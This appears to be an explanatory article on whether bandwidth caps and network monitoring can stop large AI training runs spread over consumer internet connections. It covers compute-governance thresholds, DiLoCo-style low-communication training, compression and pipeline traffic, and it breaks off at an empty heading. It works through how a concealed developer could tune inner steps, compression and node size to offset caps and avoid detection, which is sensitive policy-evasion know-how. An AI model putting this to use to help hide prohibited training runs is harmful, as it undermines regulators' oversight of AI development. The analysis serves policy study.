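# Whether bandwidth caps and network monitoring can prevent large-scale distributed training across consumer connections

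## What bandwidth caps and network monitoring are meant to stop

Bandwidth caps and network monitoring are proposed ways of enforcing limits on the training of advanced AI models. A cap would restrict the speed of consumer connections, the internet lines of households and small offices, or the amount of data they can carry. Monitoring would mean searching the traffic on those lines for signs that the machines at either end are training a model together. Interest in both comes from a weakness in compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it uses. Most such rules are based on the assumption that a developer needs a very large data centre to train a leading model, and a building of that size is hard to hide because its power consumption and satellite images reveal it. In the last few years, however, researchers have published training methods that need far less communication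 between machines. A developer could in principle use them to spread the work over many small sites linked by consumer connections, each of which might look from the outside like an office that uses a lot of electricity.

### How many chips train one model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. At each step, the processors take a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and compute a gradient, a list that gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. They then adjust every parameter slightly and move on to the next batch. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip,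 would need nearly 700 years to do that many operations at its full theoretical speed.

So developers use thousands of chips at once. The standard way to divide the labour is data parallelism, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe as training several copies of the model concurrently. Each copy, or replica, works through its own share of the data, and the replicas then combine what they have learned and return to a common model. That exchange is synchronisation. In the simplest version, with R replicas, every replica computes a gradient g from its own batch and all of them apply the average:

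new parameters = old parameters − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Afterwards all replicas are identical again, and the result is the same as if one enormous machine had processed every batch. The price is that each replica has to send and receive something as large as the model itself at every single step.

A node is one site or machine in the run. If a model is too big for one node's memory, engineers also split the model across nodes. In pipeline parallelism, they place successive groups of layers on different nodes, which pass intermediate results to one another. Each replica is then a group of nodes instead of a single node.

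### Data-centre links and household lines

Whether this is practical depends on the network. Bandwidth is the number of bits per second that a link can carry. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message. Data volume is the total data that passes over the link in a period such as a month.

Latency slows conventional training runs, in which chips update one another several times a second. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI points out that each connection adds a fixed delay and that light in optical fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Latency matters little for runs that synchronise rarely. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that transmitting the data takes several orders of magnitude longer than the round trip. The remaining network constraints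 are bandwidth and data volume, which a cap would restrict.

Modern data centres use links of 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more. A typical household line runs at tens to hundreds of megabits per second (Mbps), a megabit being a thousandth of a gigabit. Rahman cites April 2026 averages from Ookla, the company behind Speedtest, of 310 Mbps down and 57 Mbps up in the United States, and 207 down and 47 up in China. *Η Ελλάδα στην 80ή θέση στον κόσμο στο σταθερό ίντερνετ*, from the Greek news site madata.gr, gives worldwide speeds of about 140 Mbps down and 71 up from Ookla's October 2026 figures. The same October index ranks the United States one place above Vietnam, for which VietNamNet's *Internet cố định Việt Nam tăng 3 bậc* (2026) reports a download speed of 320.28 Mbps, so the American download figure has risen slightly since April, to at least 320 Mbps.

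Other measurements are much lower. BroadbandNow, a comparison site, averaged the median download speeds of the American states and got 133.7 Mbps, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Two State Broadband Rankings Tell Different Stories* (2026). In South Carolina the median upload speed was 18.6 Mbps, just under the federal broadband benchmark of 20 Mbps. Upload speeds matter more here than the headline download speeds because a node in a training run must send roughly as much as it receives.

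The gradient of a model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes if each entry is stored in two bytes. One 400 Gbps link moves that in 0.4 seconds, and a data centre has many such links working in parallel. An average American household line needs about 47 minutes to upload it, and a line at South Carolina's median speed needs nearly two and a half hours. If a training step takes ten seconds, a replica on the average line that synchronised after every step would compute for ten seconds and then wait for 47 minutes. Its compute utilisation, the share of elapsed time its processors spend training, would be well under 1 per cent.

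Low-communication training gets around this by letting each replica take many steps on its own, called inner steps (their number is written H), before it sends anything. It then sends the total change in its parameters, which is no larger than one gradient. With 500 inner steps, the replica in the example would train for 83 minutes per 47-minute upload, and utilisation would rise to about 64 per cent. DiLoCo is the best-known method of this kind, and Kryś and colleagues put the typical reduction in communication at up to a factor of 500. Compressing the updates reduces communication further. However, the replicas drift apart while they train alone, and compressed updates are slightly inaccurate.

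### Rules that assume a large cluster

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or a size of computing cluster, above which a rule applies. The main ones, on the summary in Rahman and the text of the American order, are these:

| Rule | Status | Training runs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Above 10^25 FLOP | No threshold |
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP | No threshold |
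| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP; above 10^23 if mainly on biological sequence data | Above 10^20 operations per second, with conditions on location and network |
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Proposal | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22 | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents |

The rules also differ in what they require. The EU AI Act requires developers above its compute threshold to carry out safety evaluations and adversarial testing. SB 53 requires developers above its own threshold to publish information and report incidents, and it prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. The American order required only reporting. Scher and colleagues go much further and would prohibit large training runs, along with any fine-tuning (further training of an existing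 model) above 10^23 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, an openly published model from 2024, with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, below the Californian one and 38 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs.

The European and Californian rules still apply to a training run that is split among many sites. Their thresholds are based on the number of operations, regardless of where the chips are, so a developer who trains a 10^25 FLOP model in forty rented offices has the same duties as one who trains it in a single data center. But splitting the run makes it harder for regulators to discover, because they depend on noticing the hardware when a dishonest developer doesn't report the run.

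Thresholds for clusters are easier to avoid, since a developer's machines may not meet the definition of a cluster. The cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110 applied only to machines that were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were linked by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a combined theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2023). Two halls in different towns therefore did not count as one cluster, and the average American household connection, with its 57 Mbps upload speed, was more than a thousand times too slow to meet the network condition. The capacity threshold was also high, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s.

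In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that was to run the scheme, proposed a revised definition. Its draft in the Federal Register (2024) dropped the single-data-centre requirement, so that several sites with fast enough links between them could count as one cluster. But it also raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. (Rahman gives the 300 figure for both the order and the draft, but the figure in the order is 100.) The change would have covered a large company that joined its campuses with fast private fibre, but not machines joined by slow links. The bureau had little reason then to address slow links, because it expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms.

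Scher and colleagues set their limit with small sites in mind. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, and a cluster of 16 is about 6,300 times smaller than the one in the American order. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and real runs are slower. A node just under the registration limit is a minor concern by itself, but fifty cooperating nodes could pass the prohibited total in weeks if they could work efficiently over the network, and none would have to register. The treaty is therefore the clearest case in which internet connections determine whether small, lawful sites can together carry out a prohibited training run.

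### What a network rule would consist of

A speed cap limits how many bits per second a connection may carry. Internet service providers would have to apply it on a regulator's orders, since they already control the speed of each customer's line. In the example above, a cap of 10 Mbps on uploads would lengthen each synchronisation from 47 minutes to almost four and a half hours.

A volume cap limits how much data a connection may carry in a month, and the service provider would be responsible for this cap too. A line that uploads at 57 Mbps day and night moves about 18 terabytes in 30 days. A monthly allowance of one terabyte would hold the same line to an average of 3 Mbps, though the household could still use its full speed in short bursts. The allowance would therefore restrict training traffic that recurs for weeks more than an evening's video. Under either cap, the developer can exchange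 less data by synchronising less often or compressing more, but this makes training less efficient, and the central technical question is by how much.

Traffic monitoring does not slow the connection. Analysts would infer that training is under way from the amount, timing and destination of traffic. They usually couldn't read its content because, as Rahman notes, most internet traffic is encrypted. Internet service providers could monitor household and office lines, and cloud companies could monitor rented machines. Transformer reports that cloud companies already collect data on their clients' network traffic and processor use. Kryś and colleagues think that the data volume and internet addresses of a group of machines might reveal a training run split among several clouds. They expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information, because each sees only its own part of the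 run.

Unlike monitoring, capping only the lines that serve training nodes requires a regulator to know already which lines those are, and a regulator who knows that can send an inspector instead. A cap therefore makes sense against hidden nodes only if it applies to everyone, or at least to everyone who cannot show a reason for a faster connection.

All of these measures apply to the public internet. An interconnect limit instead caps the links between machines inside a known facility, so it depends on the authorities having found the building and being able to get into it.

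### Volunteers and concealed developers

Kryś and colleagues object that policy debates mix up two arrangements that use the same technology. They reserve *distributed training* for a run across physically distant sites under one organisation's control, and *decentralised training* for a run on machines that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. Their example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in several data centres. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet with contributors on different continents. INTELLECT-1 fits the definition only loosely because a company backed it, and Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol is fully decentralised yet.

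Volunteer projects recruit in public, so they can be found without traffic analysis. Their potential size is uncertain. Folding@home, which pooled volunteers' computers for scientific work, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, but that work was very different from AI training, so the number is not a direct guide. Kryś and colleagues worry that such a project could not be shut off. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate among themselves, the run continues when some of them drop out, and there is no single operator whom a court could order to stop. A speed cap would at least affect such a project directly, since its members do depend on their household connections. A regulator would learn little from a detector that it could not learn from the project's own website. The harder legal problem is deciding who is responsible for a collective run.

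A funded developer who wants to stay hidden poses almost the opposite problem. Somebody owns the hardware, pays the staff and could go to court, but the authorities do not know who or where they are. Kryś and colleagues describe a developer that divides a run among several cloud providers. They call this compute structuring, and it resembles splitting bank transactions into amounts too small to report. Rahman models a developer that uses its own chips, in nodes of no more than 16 H100-equivalents on 100 Mbps lines, while the government actively searches for it. A cap on household plans might barely affect this developer, because each node holds hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware and, as Rahman observes, a better internet connection costs a negligible amount by comparison. The cap would have to cover business lines as well. Nodes in another country would escape it unless that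 country adopted the same rule, though monitoring at home might still detect traffic that crosses the border.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study compute governance, told Transformer that fears of concealment on this scale are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even across several locations, and a government can track their chip purchases. According to the article, hidden sites would also need large amounts of new fibre between them, and the construction would be conspicuous. The fibre argument is now weak. It assumes heavy synchronisation traffic, and it was made when the available example was a model with 10 billion parameters, but by 2026 a group had trained one with 72 billion over the internet. The ownership argument is stronger because it does not depend on the network, but it concerns frontier models.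 The treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier, and Rahman puts the hardware needed to reach it at under $2 million, which many more than a dozen buyers could afford.

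## How much data a training run has to exchange

How much a slow connection delays a distributed run depends on how much data the replicas have to send. The size of the model, the number of synchronisations and the speed of the connection are enough to estimate the amount of data and the time needed to send it.

### Synchronising at every step

In the simplest kind of data parallelism, every update contains one number for each parameter. For a model with N parameters, b bits per number and a line that uploads U bits per second,

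time to send one update = N × b / U

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, each update is about 2.7 terabytes. At 60 Mbps, a node would take about eight days to send one update and receive another. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 63 million, which is about 235,000 steps. With eight days of communication per step, the run would take about 5,000 years.

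The estimate is somewhat too high, because it adds the upload time to an equally long download. A household line carries traffic in both directions at once and usually downloads faster, so four days per update is more realistic. Training would still take more than 2,500 years. Epoch AI also uses the formula to calculate that a model whose replicas had to synchronise within ten minutes over such lines could have at most about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3. A speed cap is unnecessary to prevent this kind of training, because household lines are already too slow for it.

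### Sending updates less often

If each replica takes H inner steps between synchronisations, the cost of an update is spread over all of them:

communication time per step = N × b / (U × H)

With 500 inner steps, the highest number that Epoch AI cites from the original DiLoCo experiments, the 5,000 years shrink to about ten.

Raising H, the number of local training steps between exchanges, makes a node send updates less often but doesn't make each update smaller. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that plain DiLoCo divides total traffic by H but does not reduce peak bandwidth. The connection is idle for a long stretch and then runs at full speed. Doubling H therefore halves the monthly volume, which helps under a volume cap. Under a speed cap, each burst still takes as long as before, though there are half as many.

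### Sending smaller updates

Compression by a factor c gives

time to send one update = N × b / (c × U)

The easy way to compress is to round the numbers. Rounding from 32 bits to 8 makes c equal to 4, and rounding to 4 bits makes it 8. A more drastic way is to send only the largest entries. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined both methods to train a model of 72 billion parameters over the internet. Each node divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to two bits. Each number kept needs another 12 bits to record its position in the block. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits to 896, so c is about 146.

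The node uses a method called error feedback. It stores the part of each update that it does not send, reduces it by 5 per cent and adds it to the next update, so a small change that keeps pointing in the same direction is eventually sent.

Most of the 896 bits are addresses, which could in theory be stored more compactly. Lidin and colleagues calculate that an ideal code would need 7.36 bits per address, which would raise c from 146 to nearly 220, but they found that coding schemes close to the ideal added too much overhead. The figure of 146 is also less impressive than it looks beside other figures, because it is measured against updates stored at 32 bits per parameter. Compared with 16-bit updates, the same method saves a factor of 73.

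In Epoch AI's example, combining 500 inner steps with 146-fold compression would cut communication time from 5,000 years to less than a month. That combination is hypothetical. The Covenant-72B run synchronised every 30 steps, and at that interval the same compression would cut the time to a little over a year.

### Training while the update travels

If a step takes t seconds and a node stops for T seconds to synchronise,

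compute utilisation = H × t / (H × t + T)

A node can avoid the wait if it goes on training while its update is on the way. A round then lasts as long as the slower of the two activities, and the network does not delay training at all provided that

T ≤ H × t

In words, a synchronisation must take no longer than the inner steps between two synchronisations.

Douillard and colleagues achieve the overlap by splitting the model into 24 fragments. Each fragment is due once every 24 steps, so a node sends one at each step and has two in transit at any time. This spreads the bursts into a fairly even stream, which lowers peak traffic as well as the total, but the node trains for a step or two on slightly outdated parameters. They calculate that a model with 5 billion parameters, trained at two sites with five-second steps, would need 21 Gbps between the sites to reach 90 per cent utilisation with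 ordinary data parallelism, and 0.34 Gbps with their method. Rounding updates to four bits would reduce this to 0.08 Gbps, or 80 Mbps, which some household lines can already upload.

Overlapping communication with computation can at most double the speed of a run, because the run still takes as long as the slower of the two, which is at least half of their combined time. According to Epoch AI, the nodes of INTELLECT-1 trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for about 7. Overlapping the two would have saved less than a sixth of the time, but it would also have let the run proceed at full speed on connections five times slower. A cap would not slow such a run until synchronisation took longer than training.

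Under Epoch AI's assumptions about scaling, overlap would have made room for a model about 2.7 times the size, rather than five times. Developers usually train a larger model on more processors, so the training phase gets shorter while the update takes longer.

### A model of 100 billion parameters under a speed cap

For a model with 100 billion parameters at 32 bits each, an uncompressed update is 400 gigabytes, and 146-fold compression reduces it to about 2.7 gigabytes. The table counts only the upload and assumes 40 seconds per step, based on the Covenant-72B run, in which nodes completed 30 steps in 20 minutes.

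| Upload speed | Time to upload one update | Fewest inner steps that hide it | Utilisation with 30 inner steps, no overlap | Utilisation with 500 inner steps, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Mbps (US average) | 6 minutes | 10 | 76% | 98% |
| 10 Mbps | 37 minutes | 55 | 35% | 90% |
| 1 Mbps | 6 hours | 548 | 5% | 48% |

Today's average connection speed is hardly an obstacle. A cap of 10 Mbps would seriously slow a run that synchronised every 30 inner steps, but the developer could restore full speed by overlapping communication with computation and synchronising every 55 steps. The cap would have to fall to around 1 Mbps, a twentieth of the US federal benchmark for broadband uploads, before maintaining full speed required more than the 500 inner steps used in the DiLoCo experiments.

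In these rows, T is inversely proportional to the speed of the line, so if a cap makes the line k times slower, H × c must become k times larger to keep T the same. At least as far as time is concerned, changing the settings of the training method can exactly offset each tightening of the cap.

A volume cap also limits how often a node can upload. One terabyte a month allows about 365 uploads of this size, or one every two hours, which is roughly 180 inner steps at 40 seconds per step. If the provider also counts downloads, and the node downloads as much as it uploads, the interval doubles to roughly 360 steps.

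It may seem that a cap would at least keep models small. The arithmetic gives no support to that. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a node that achieves F operations per second and processes B tokens per step needs 6 × N × B / F seconds for the step. Put into the condition above, this gives the upload speed that a node needs:

U ≥ b × F / (6 × c × H × B)

The bandwidth required does not depend on the model's size, N, because a model twice as large takes twice as long to send but also twice as long to train. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a training system for contributors' own machines, reports the same result for its method of averaging replicas.

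The remaining variable in the formula is F, the computing power of the node using the connection. With Covenant's settings for H, c and batch size, a node of 16 H100s that achieves 40 per cent of its theoretical speed needs an upload speed of about 20 Mbps. A node with half the chips needs about 10 Mbps. For given training settings, a speed cap therefore limits how much computing power one connection can usefully serve. Developers can respond by using smaller nodes, as long as each node's memory can still hold the model. They can also use larger batches, which give each node more work between synchronisations. However, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that extra tokens in a batch improve the model less and less beyond a point called the critical batch size.

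### Downloading one average or every update

Whether the upload is the bottleneck, as the examples so far have assumed, depends on how the nodes combine their updates. With R replicas, there are several ways to do this.

| Design | Each node uploads | Each node downloads |
|---|---|---|
| A central server averages the updates | 1 update | 1 averaged update |
| The nodes form a ring and add up the updates in portions | 2(R − 1)/R updates | 2(R − 1)/R updates |
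| Every node fetches all the others' updates and averages them itself | 1 update | R − 1 updates |

In a ring, each node passes portions of its update to the next node, which adds its own portions and passes the sums on. The completed sums then travel round the ring once more so that every node receives them. As the ring grows, the data each node sends approaches, but never exceeds, twice the size of one update. With a central server, only the server's load depends on the number of participants.

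Lidin and colleagues use the design in which every node downloads everyone else's updates. Nodes upload compressed updates to commercial cloud storage, a validator program selects which to include, and all participants download the selected files. Nodes never have to connect to each other directly, which suits a project open to strangers, but each node's download grows with the number of participants. In the 100-billion-parameter example with 20 nodes, each would download 19 updates, or 52 gigabytes. This would take 22 minutes at the American average of 310 Mbps, compared with 6 minutes for the upload. With 100 nodes, the download would take nearly two hours. On an average American connection, the download takes longer than the upload once there are seven nodes, so a cap on download speeds would affect runs of this design more than a cap on upload speeds.

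The timings published for Covenant-72B do not fit this arithmetic. An update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading one at 110 Mbps takes 143 seconds and downloading 19 at 500 Mbps takes ten minutes, but Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange at those speeds. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the compression method, gives the same 70 seconds for a test with a 70-billion-parameter model and says the test node never exceeded those speeds, which makes the gap harder to explain. The size of the update follows directly from the published settings, so it is a safer basis for judging a cap than the reported timings.

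When updates are sparse, averaging on a server requires somewhat more data than the table suggests. Each node picks its own 64 entries out of 4,096, and the average contains every entry that any node picked. With 20 nodes, the average can have entries in nearly a third of all positions, and with 64 or more it can have them everywhere. At four bits per parameter, a full average would be 50 gigabytes in the example, about as much as 18 separate updates. Nodes in a small group may as well download each update separately, but those in a large group would do better to download the average, which stays at 50 gigabytes however many nodes join. That download takes 22 minutes at 310 Mbps, or 32 inner steps of 40 seconds. The server could shorten it by compressing the average again, with a further loss of accuracy.

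### Pipelines and the square-cube law

All of this assumes that a node can hold the whole model. If it can't, engineers turn to pipeline parallelism. With the layers split into S stages, each node holds and synchronises only its own share:

size of one node's update = N × b / (c × S)

The saving comes with a new kind of traffic. Nodes have to pass on their intermediate results, called activations, for every piece of text at every inner step. If d is the width of the model (the number of values that represent each token between layers), then for a piece of n tokens each boundary between stages carries

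n × d × b / c bits

on the way forward and as much again on the way back, when the gradients return. H does not occur in this formula, so a developer can't reduce pipeline traffic by synchronising less often.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer machines. They report that with a width of 5,120 and pieces of 4,096 tokens, the uncompressed activations come to 671 megabits at each boundary between stages, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbps. They solved this by designing the model so that nodes can send about 51 numbers per token between stages instead of 5,120. The receiving node can rebuild the full activations exactly because the model's structure prevents them from containing anything the 51 numbers cannot express.

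Even after this hundredfold reduction, they estimated that a contributor needed 113 Mbps in the worst case, or 186 Mbps if the replicas of each stage exchanged their parameters at 32 bits instead of 16. Pipeline traffic accounts for about 40 Mbps of either total. They set the entry requirement at 200 Mbps, more than three times the average American upload speed, after tests in which exchanges failed more often at 50 and 100 Mbps.

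Pipelines become easier to run over slow lines as models grow. A layer of width d has roughly 12 × d² parameters, and every token passes through all of them, so the computation per token grows with the square of the width, while the activations grow only in proportion to the width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computation, so each unit of computing power needs half the bandwidth. Epoch AI credits this observation, known as the square-cube law, to a 2023 paper by Ryabinin and colleagues on a system called SWARM. The name refers to how the two quantities scale for a batch of d tokens, where d × d numbers cross the boundary between stages and multiplying them by a layer's d × d weights takes on the order of d³ operations.

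For a stage of L layers, the same bookkeeping as before gives the speed that a node needs if pipeline traffic is to stay hidden behind computation:

U ≥ b × F / (36 × c × L × d)

If the node of 16 H100s from the earlier example holds 20 layers of width 8,192, a quarter of a model the size of Covenant-72B, it needs about 340 Mbps with hundredfold compression. That is some 17 times what it needs to synchronise a full replica. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) finds the same range in simulation, where a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages keeps its utilisation above 97 per cent on links of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps if the nodes compress their activations. A speed cap of 10 Mbps would thus slow pipelines much more than whole replicas. The exception is a pipeline of weak machines, because U is proportional to F and a single consumer graphics card is perhaps a hundredth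 as fast as such a node.

It is harder to say how much relief the square-cube law will bring. Long (2024) used the law early on, in *Decentralized Training Looms*, to answer sceptics who expected larger models to be less and less suited to training over the internet. Long is also an author of *Agora* and works for the company behind it, Pluralis Research, which has a commercial interest in how much the law helps. The derivation is sound, but it requires stages to get deeper or wider, and a consumer machine's memory limits both. Developers of larger models would have to add stages, and each added stage lengthens the route. The law also does not apply to synchronisation between replicas, where traffic and computation both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

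### Where latency matters

For replicas that synchronise rarely, the 100-billion-parameter example supports Rahman's finding that latency hardly matters. The six-minute upload lasts as long as 3,800 round trips of 100 milliseconds. Even in a ring of 100 nodes, where the portions make 198 hops one after another, latency would account for only about 20 seconds of a transfer lasting nearly 13 minutes. Capping the line's speed makes latency matter even less, because it lengthens the transfer without adding to the delay.

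Pipelines, by contrast, exchange small messages constantly. In *Agora*, a coordinating program sends each piece of text to one stage, waits for the result and forwards it to the next. Seven stages forward and seven back make 14 round trips, which at the maximum permitted latency of 80 milliseconds take more than a second in total, before any computation. Sending the compressed activations takes only about 0.03 seconds at 200 Mbps, less than a single round trip, so a faster connection would help little. In the live run, Avraham and colleagues found that above the entry requirement, throughput depended on latency and processor type, and additional bandwidth made no difference.

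Nodes can avoid sitting idle during network delays if many pieces of text are processed at once, so that each node always has one to work on while others are in transit. *Agora* does this by adding coordinating programs until throughput stops rising. This works only up to a point, because the programs and nodes find one another through a shared directory that slows down as it grows. Larger models also reduce the effect of delay, because a fixed round-trip time is a smaller share of a longer computation.

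Tensor parallelism, in which several processors share the work of each layer, is too slow to use over the internet because the processors have to exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications. Epoch AI puts the delay per training step at 4 × (number of layers) × latency, so a model with 120 layers needs 480 exchanges. These take about 4 milliseconds inside a data centre, at 9 microseconds each, but would take 48 seconds over the internet, at 100 milliseconds each, from latency alone. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a node, and the smallest useful node is one that can process whole layers by itself.

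### What the formulas leave out

According to these formulas, a developer who set H to 10,000 and c to 1,000 could train a model of any size at full speed, even under a cap that left households only enough bandwidth for email, but the model would probably be poor. Rahman illustrates the danger of drift by picturing error as height. Two replicas may descend into parallel valleys, and their average may lie on the hill between them. Error feedback corrects the inaccuracies of compression only after a delay. A run can therefore keep every processor busy and still need far more computation than a data centre would to produce an equally good model. The main effect of a cap on a developer is this extra computation. The amount depends on how fast quality falls as H, c and the number of replicas rise, which researchers can find out only by training models and comparing them.

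## Controlled experiments on training with little communication

To measure the loss of quality, researchers train the same model twice on the same amount of text, once in the ordinary way and once with rare or compressed synchronisation. They then compare the two models' loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The difference is often only 1 or 2 per cent, but this matters because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the results of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which cover models of many sizes, doubling compute lowers loss by only about 3 per cent. A model whose loss is 1 per cent higher has therefore lost the benefit of roughly a fifth of its training.

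### Inner and outer optimisers

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, set the pattern for most later methods. Each replica trains by itself with AdamW, the optimiser that developers commonly use for language models, which keeps running averages of recent gradients and uses them to choose a step size for each parameter. This is the inner optimiser. After H steps, every replica works out how far its parameters have moved since the last synchronisation, and the replicas average these changes. An outer optimiser then treats the average as if it were a gradient and takes one large step with it:

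Δ = average over all replicas of (θ_old − θ_r)

m ← β × m + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − α × (Δ + β × m)

Here θ_old is the last common model, θ_r is replica r's updated copy of it, and α sets the size of the outer step. The momentum m is a fading sum of past changes, and β, usually 0.9, sets how slowly it fades. When successive changes point the same way, m builds up and the outer steps get longer, while changes in random directions mostly cancel. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule reduces to averaging the replicas. The replicas never exchange AdamW's running averages, so they add no traffic.

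Outer momentum lowers DiLoCo's loss considerably. In a test with a 512-million-parameter model, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reports a loss of 2.76 with it and 2.87 without it.

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported that eight replicas did as well as ordinary training on C4, a standard collection of web text, while communicating 500 times less. The method also worked when replicas trained on different kinds of text and when machines left or joined during the run. Epoch AI, however, describes the result at 500 inner steps as a small reduction in performance. The models were small by current standards. According to Charles and colleagues, the early DiLoCo tests used models with at most 1.1 billion parameters.

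*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) added the two refinements described in the previous section, synchronising the model in fragments and training while a fragment is in transit. Epoch AI puts the total saving in bandwidth, including four-bit rounding, at about a hundredfold. Each replica keeps training its old version of a fragment until the averaged one arrives, then either overwrites the old version or blends the two. An equal blend helped with two replicas and delays of ten steps or more. DeepMind later found that with more replicas, overwriting works best, because each one's own progress then carries less information than the average does. Short delays barely affect quality, but a speed cap would lengthen them.

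### The cost of adding replicas

Charles and colleagues tested how DiLoCo's quality changes with model size and the number of replicas. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with 30 inner steps and about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For each combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the differences. The percentages show how much higher DiLoCo's loss was than ordinary training's.

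| Parameters | Loss with ordinary training | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Each doubling of the number of replicas makes the model worse, but the penalty for using eight replicas shrinks with each increase in model size. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a developer using eight replicas would need about 80 per cent more computation to make up the difference at 90 million parameters, but only about a quarter more at 2.4 billion.

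Epoch AI reads the same experiments as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. The two estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training at every model size, by 0.4 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters. The gain comes entirely from the outer momentum, which a data centre could use too. Compared with single-replica DiLoCo, eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters need nearly 40 per cent more compute.

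Charles and colleagues fitted scaling laws to these results, which predicted that DiLoCo with two replicas would outperform ordinary training above several billion parameters. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using settings taken from the scaling laws without further tuning. DiLoCo performed better, as predicted, with less than a hundredth of the communication. However, a run hidden in small offices would need dozens of replicas rather than two.

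Results for more replicas are less encouraging. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) used DiLoCo, again with 30 inner steps, as a baseline for its own method. For a model with 134 million parameters, ordinary training reached a loss of 3.18, and DiLoCo reached 3.30 with 8 replicas, 3.40 with 16 and 3.53 with 32. The loss with 32 replicas is 11 per cent higher than with ordinary training, a gap that would take something like seven or eight times the compute to close. Yet with 551 million parameters and 16 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was only about 1 per cent higher (2.67 against 2.64).

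One reason why extra replicas hurt is that they usually share a batch of fixed size. Each of 32 replicas trains on a thirty-second of it, so its gradients are noisier. The replicas also move apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the changes that different replicas make between synchronisations are almost at right angles to one another. If M such changes all have length ℓ, their average has a length of only

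ℓ / √M

which is 35 per cent of ℓ for 8 replicas and 25 per cent for 16. The outer steps therefore shrink as replicas join, unless the developer retunes the outer optimiser. DeepMind's remedy is to average the lengths and the directions separately and multiply the results. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. It did not remove the penalty completely, because runs with two, four or eight replicas scored about 37 on the image benchmarks.

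It is less clear why larger models suffer less, but part of the reason is probably that they train for longer. The 134-million-parameter model above trained for only about 1,300 steps, so its replicas synchronised about 43 times, while those of the 551-million-parameter model synchronised about 175 times. DeepMind tested training length separately by keeping the model at 2 billion parameters and the number of replicas at eight. On text, the low-communication version scored 0.7 points below ordinary training with 26 billion tokens, 0.3 points above it with 260 billion, and 0.4 above it with 1.3 trillion. This helps a developer who wants to train a large model over slow connections, since such a run would be long anyway.

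However, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training when used with nanochat, a small open-source program for training chatbots. DeepMind's researchers take the result to mean that later fine-tuning does not repair a gap left by the main training run. The experiment also suggests that an ordinary developer may not match the results of the laboratory that invented DiLoCo.

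### Sparse updates and error feedback

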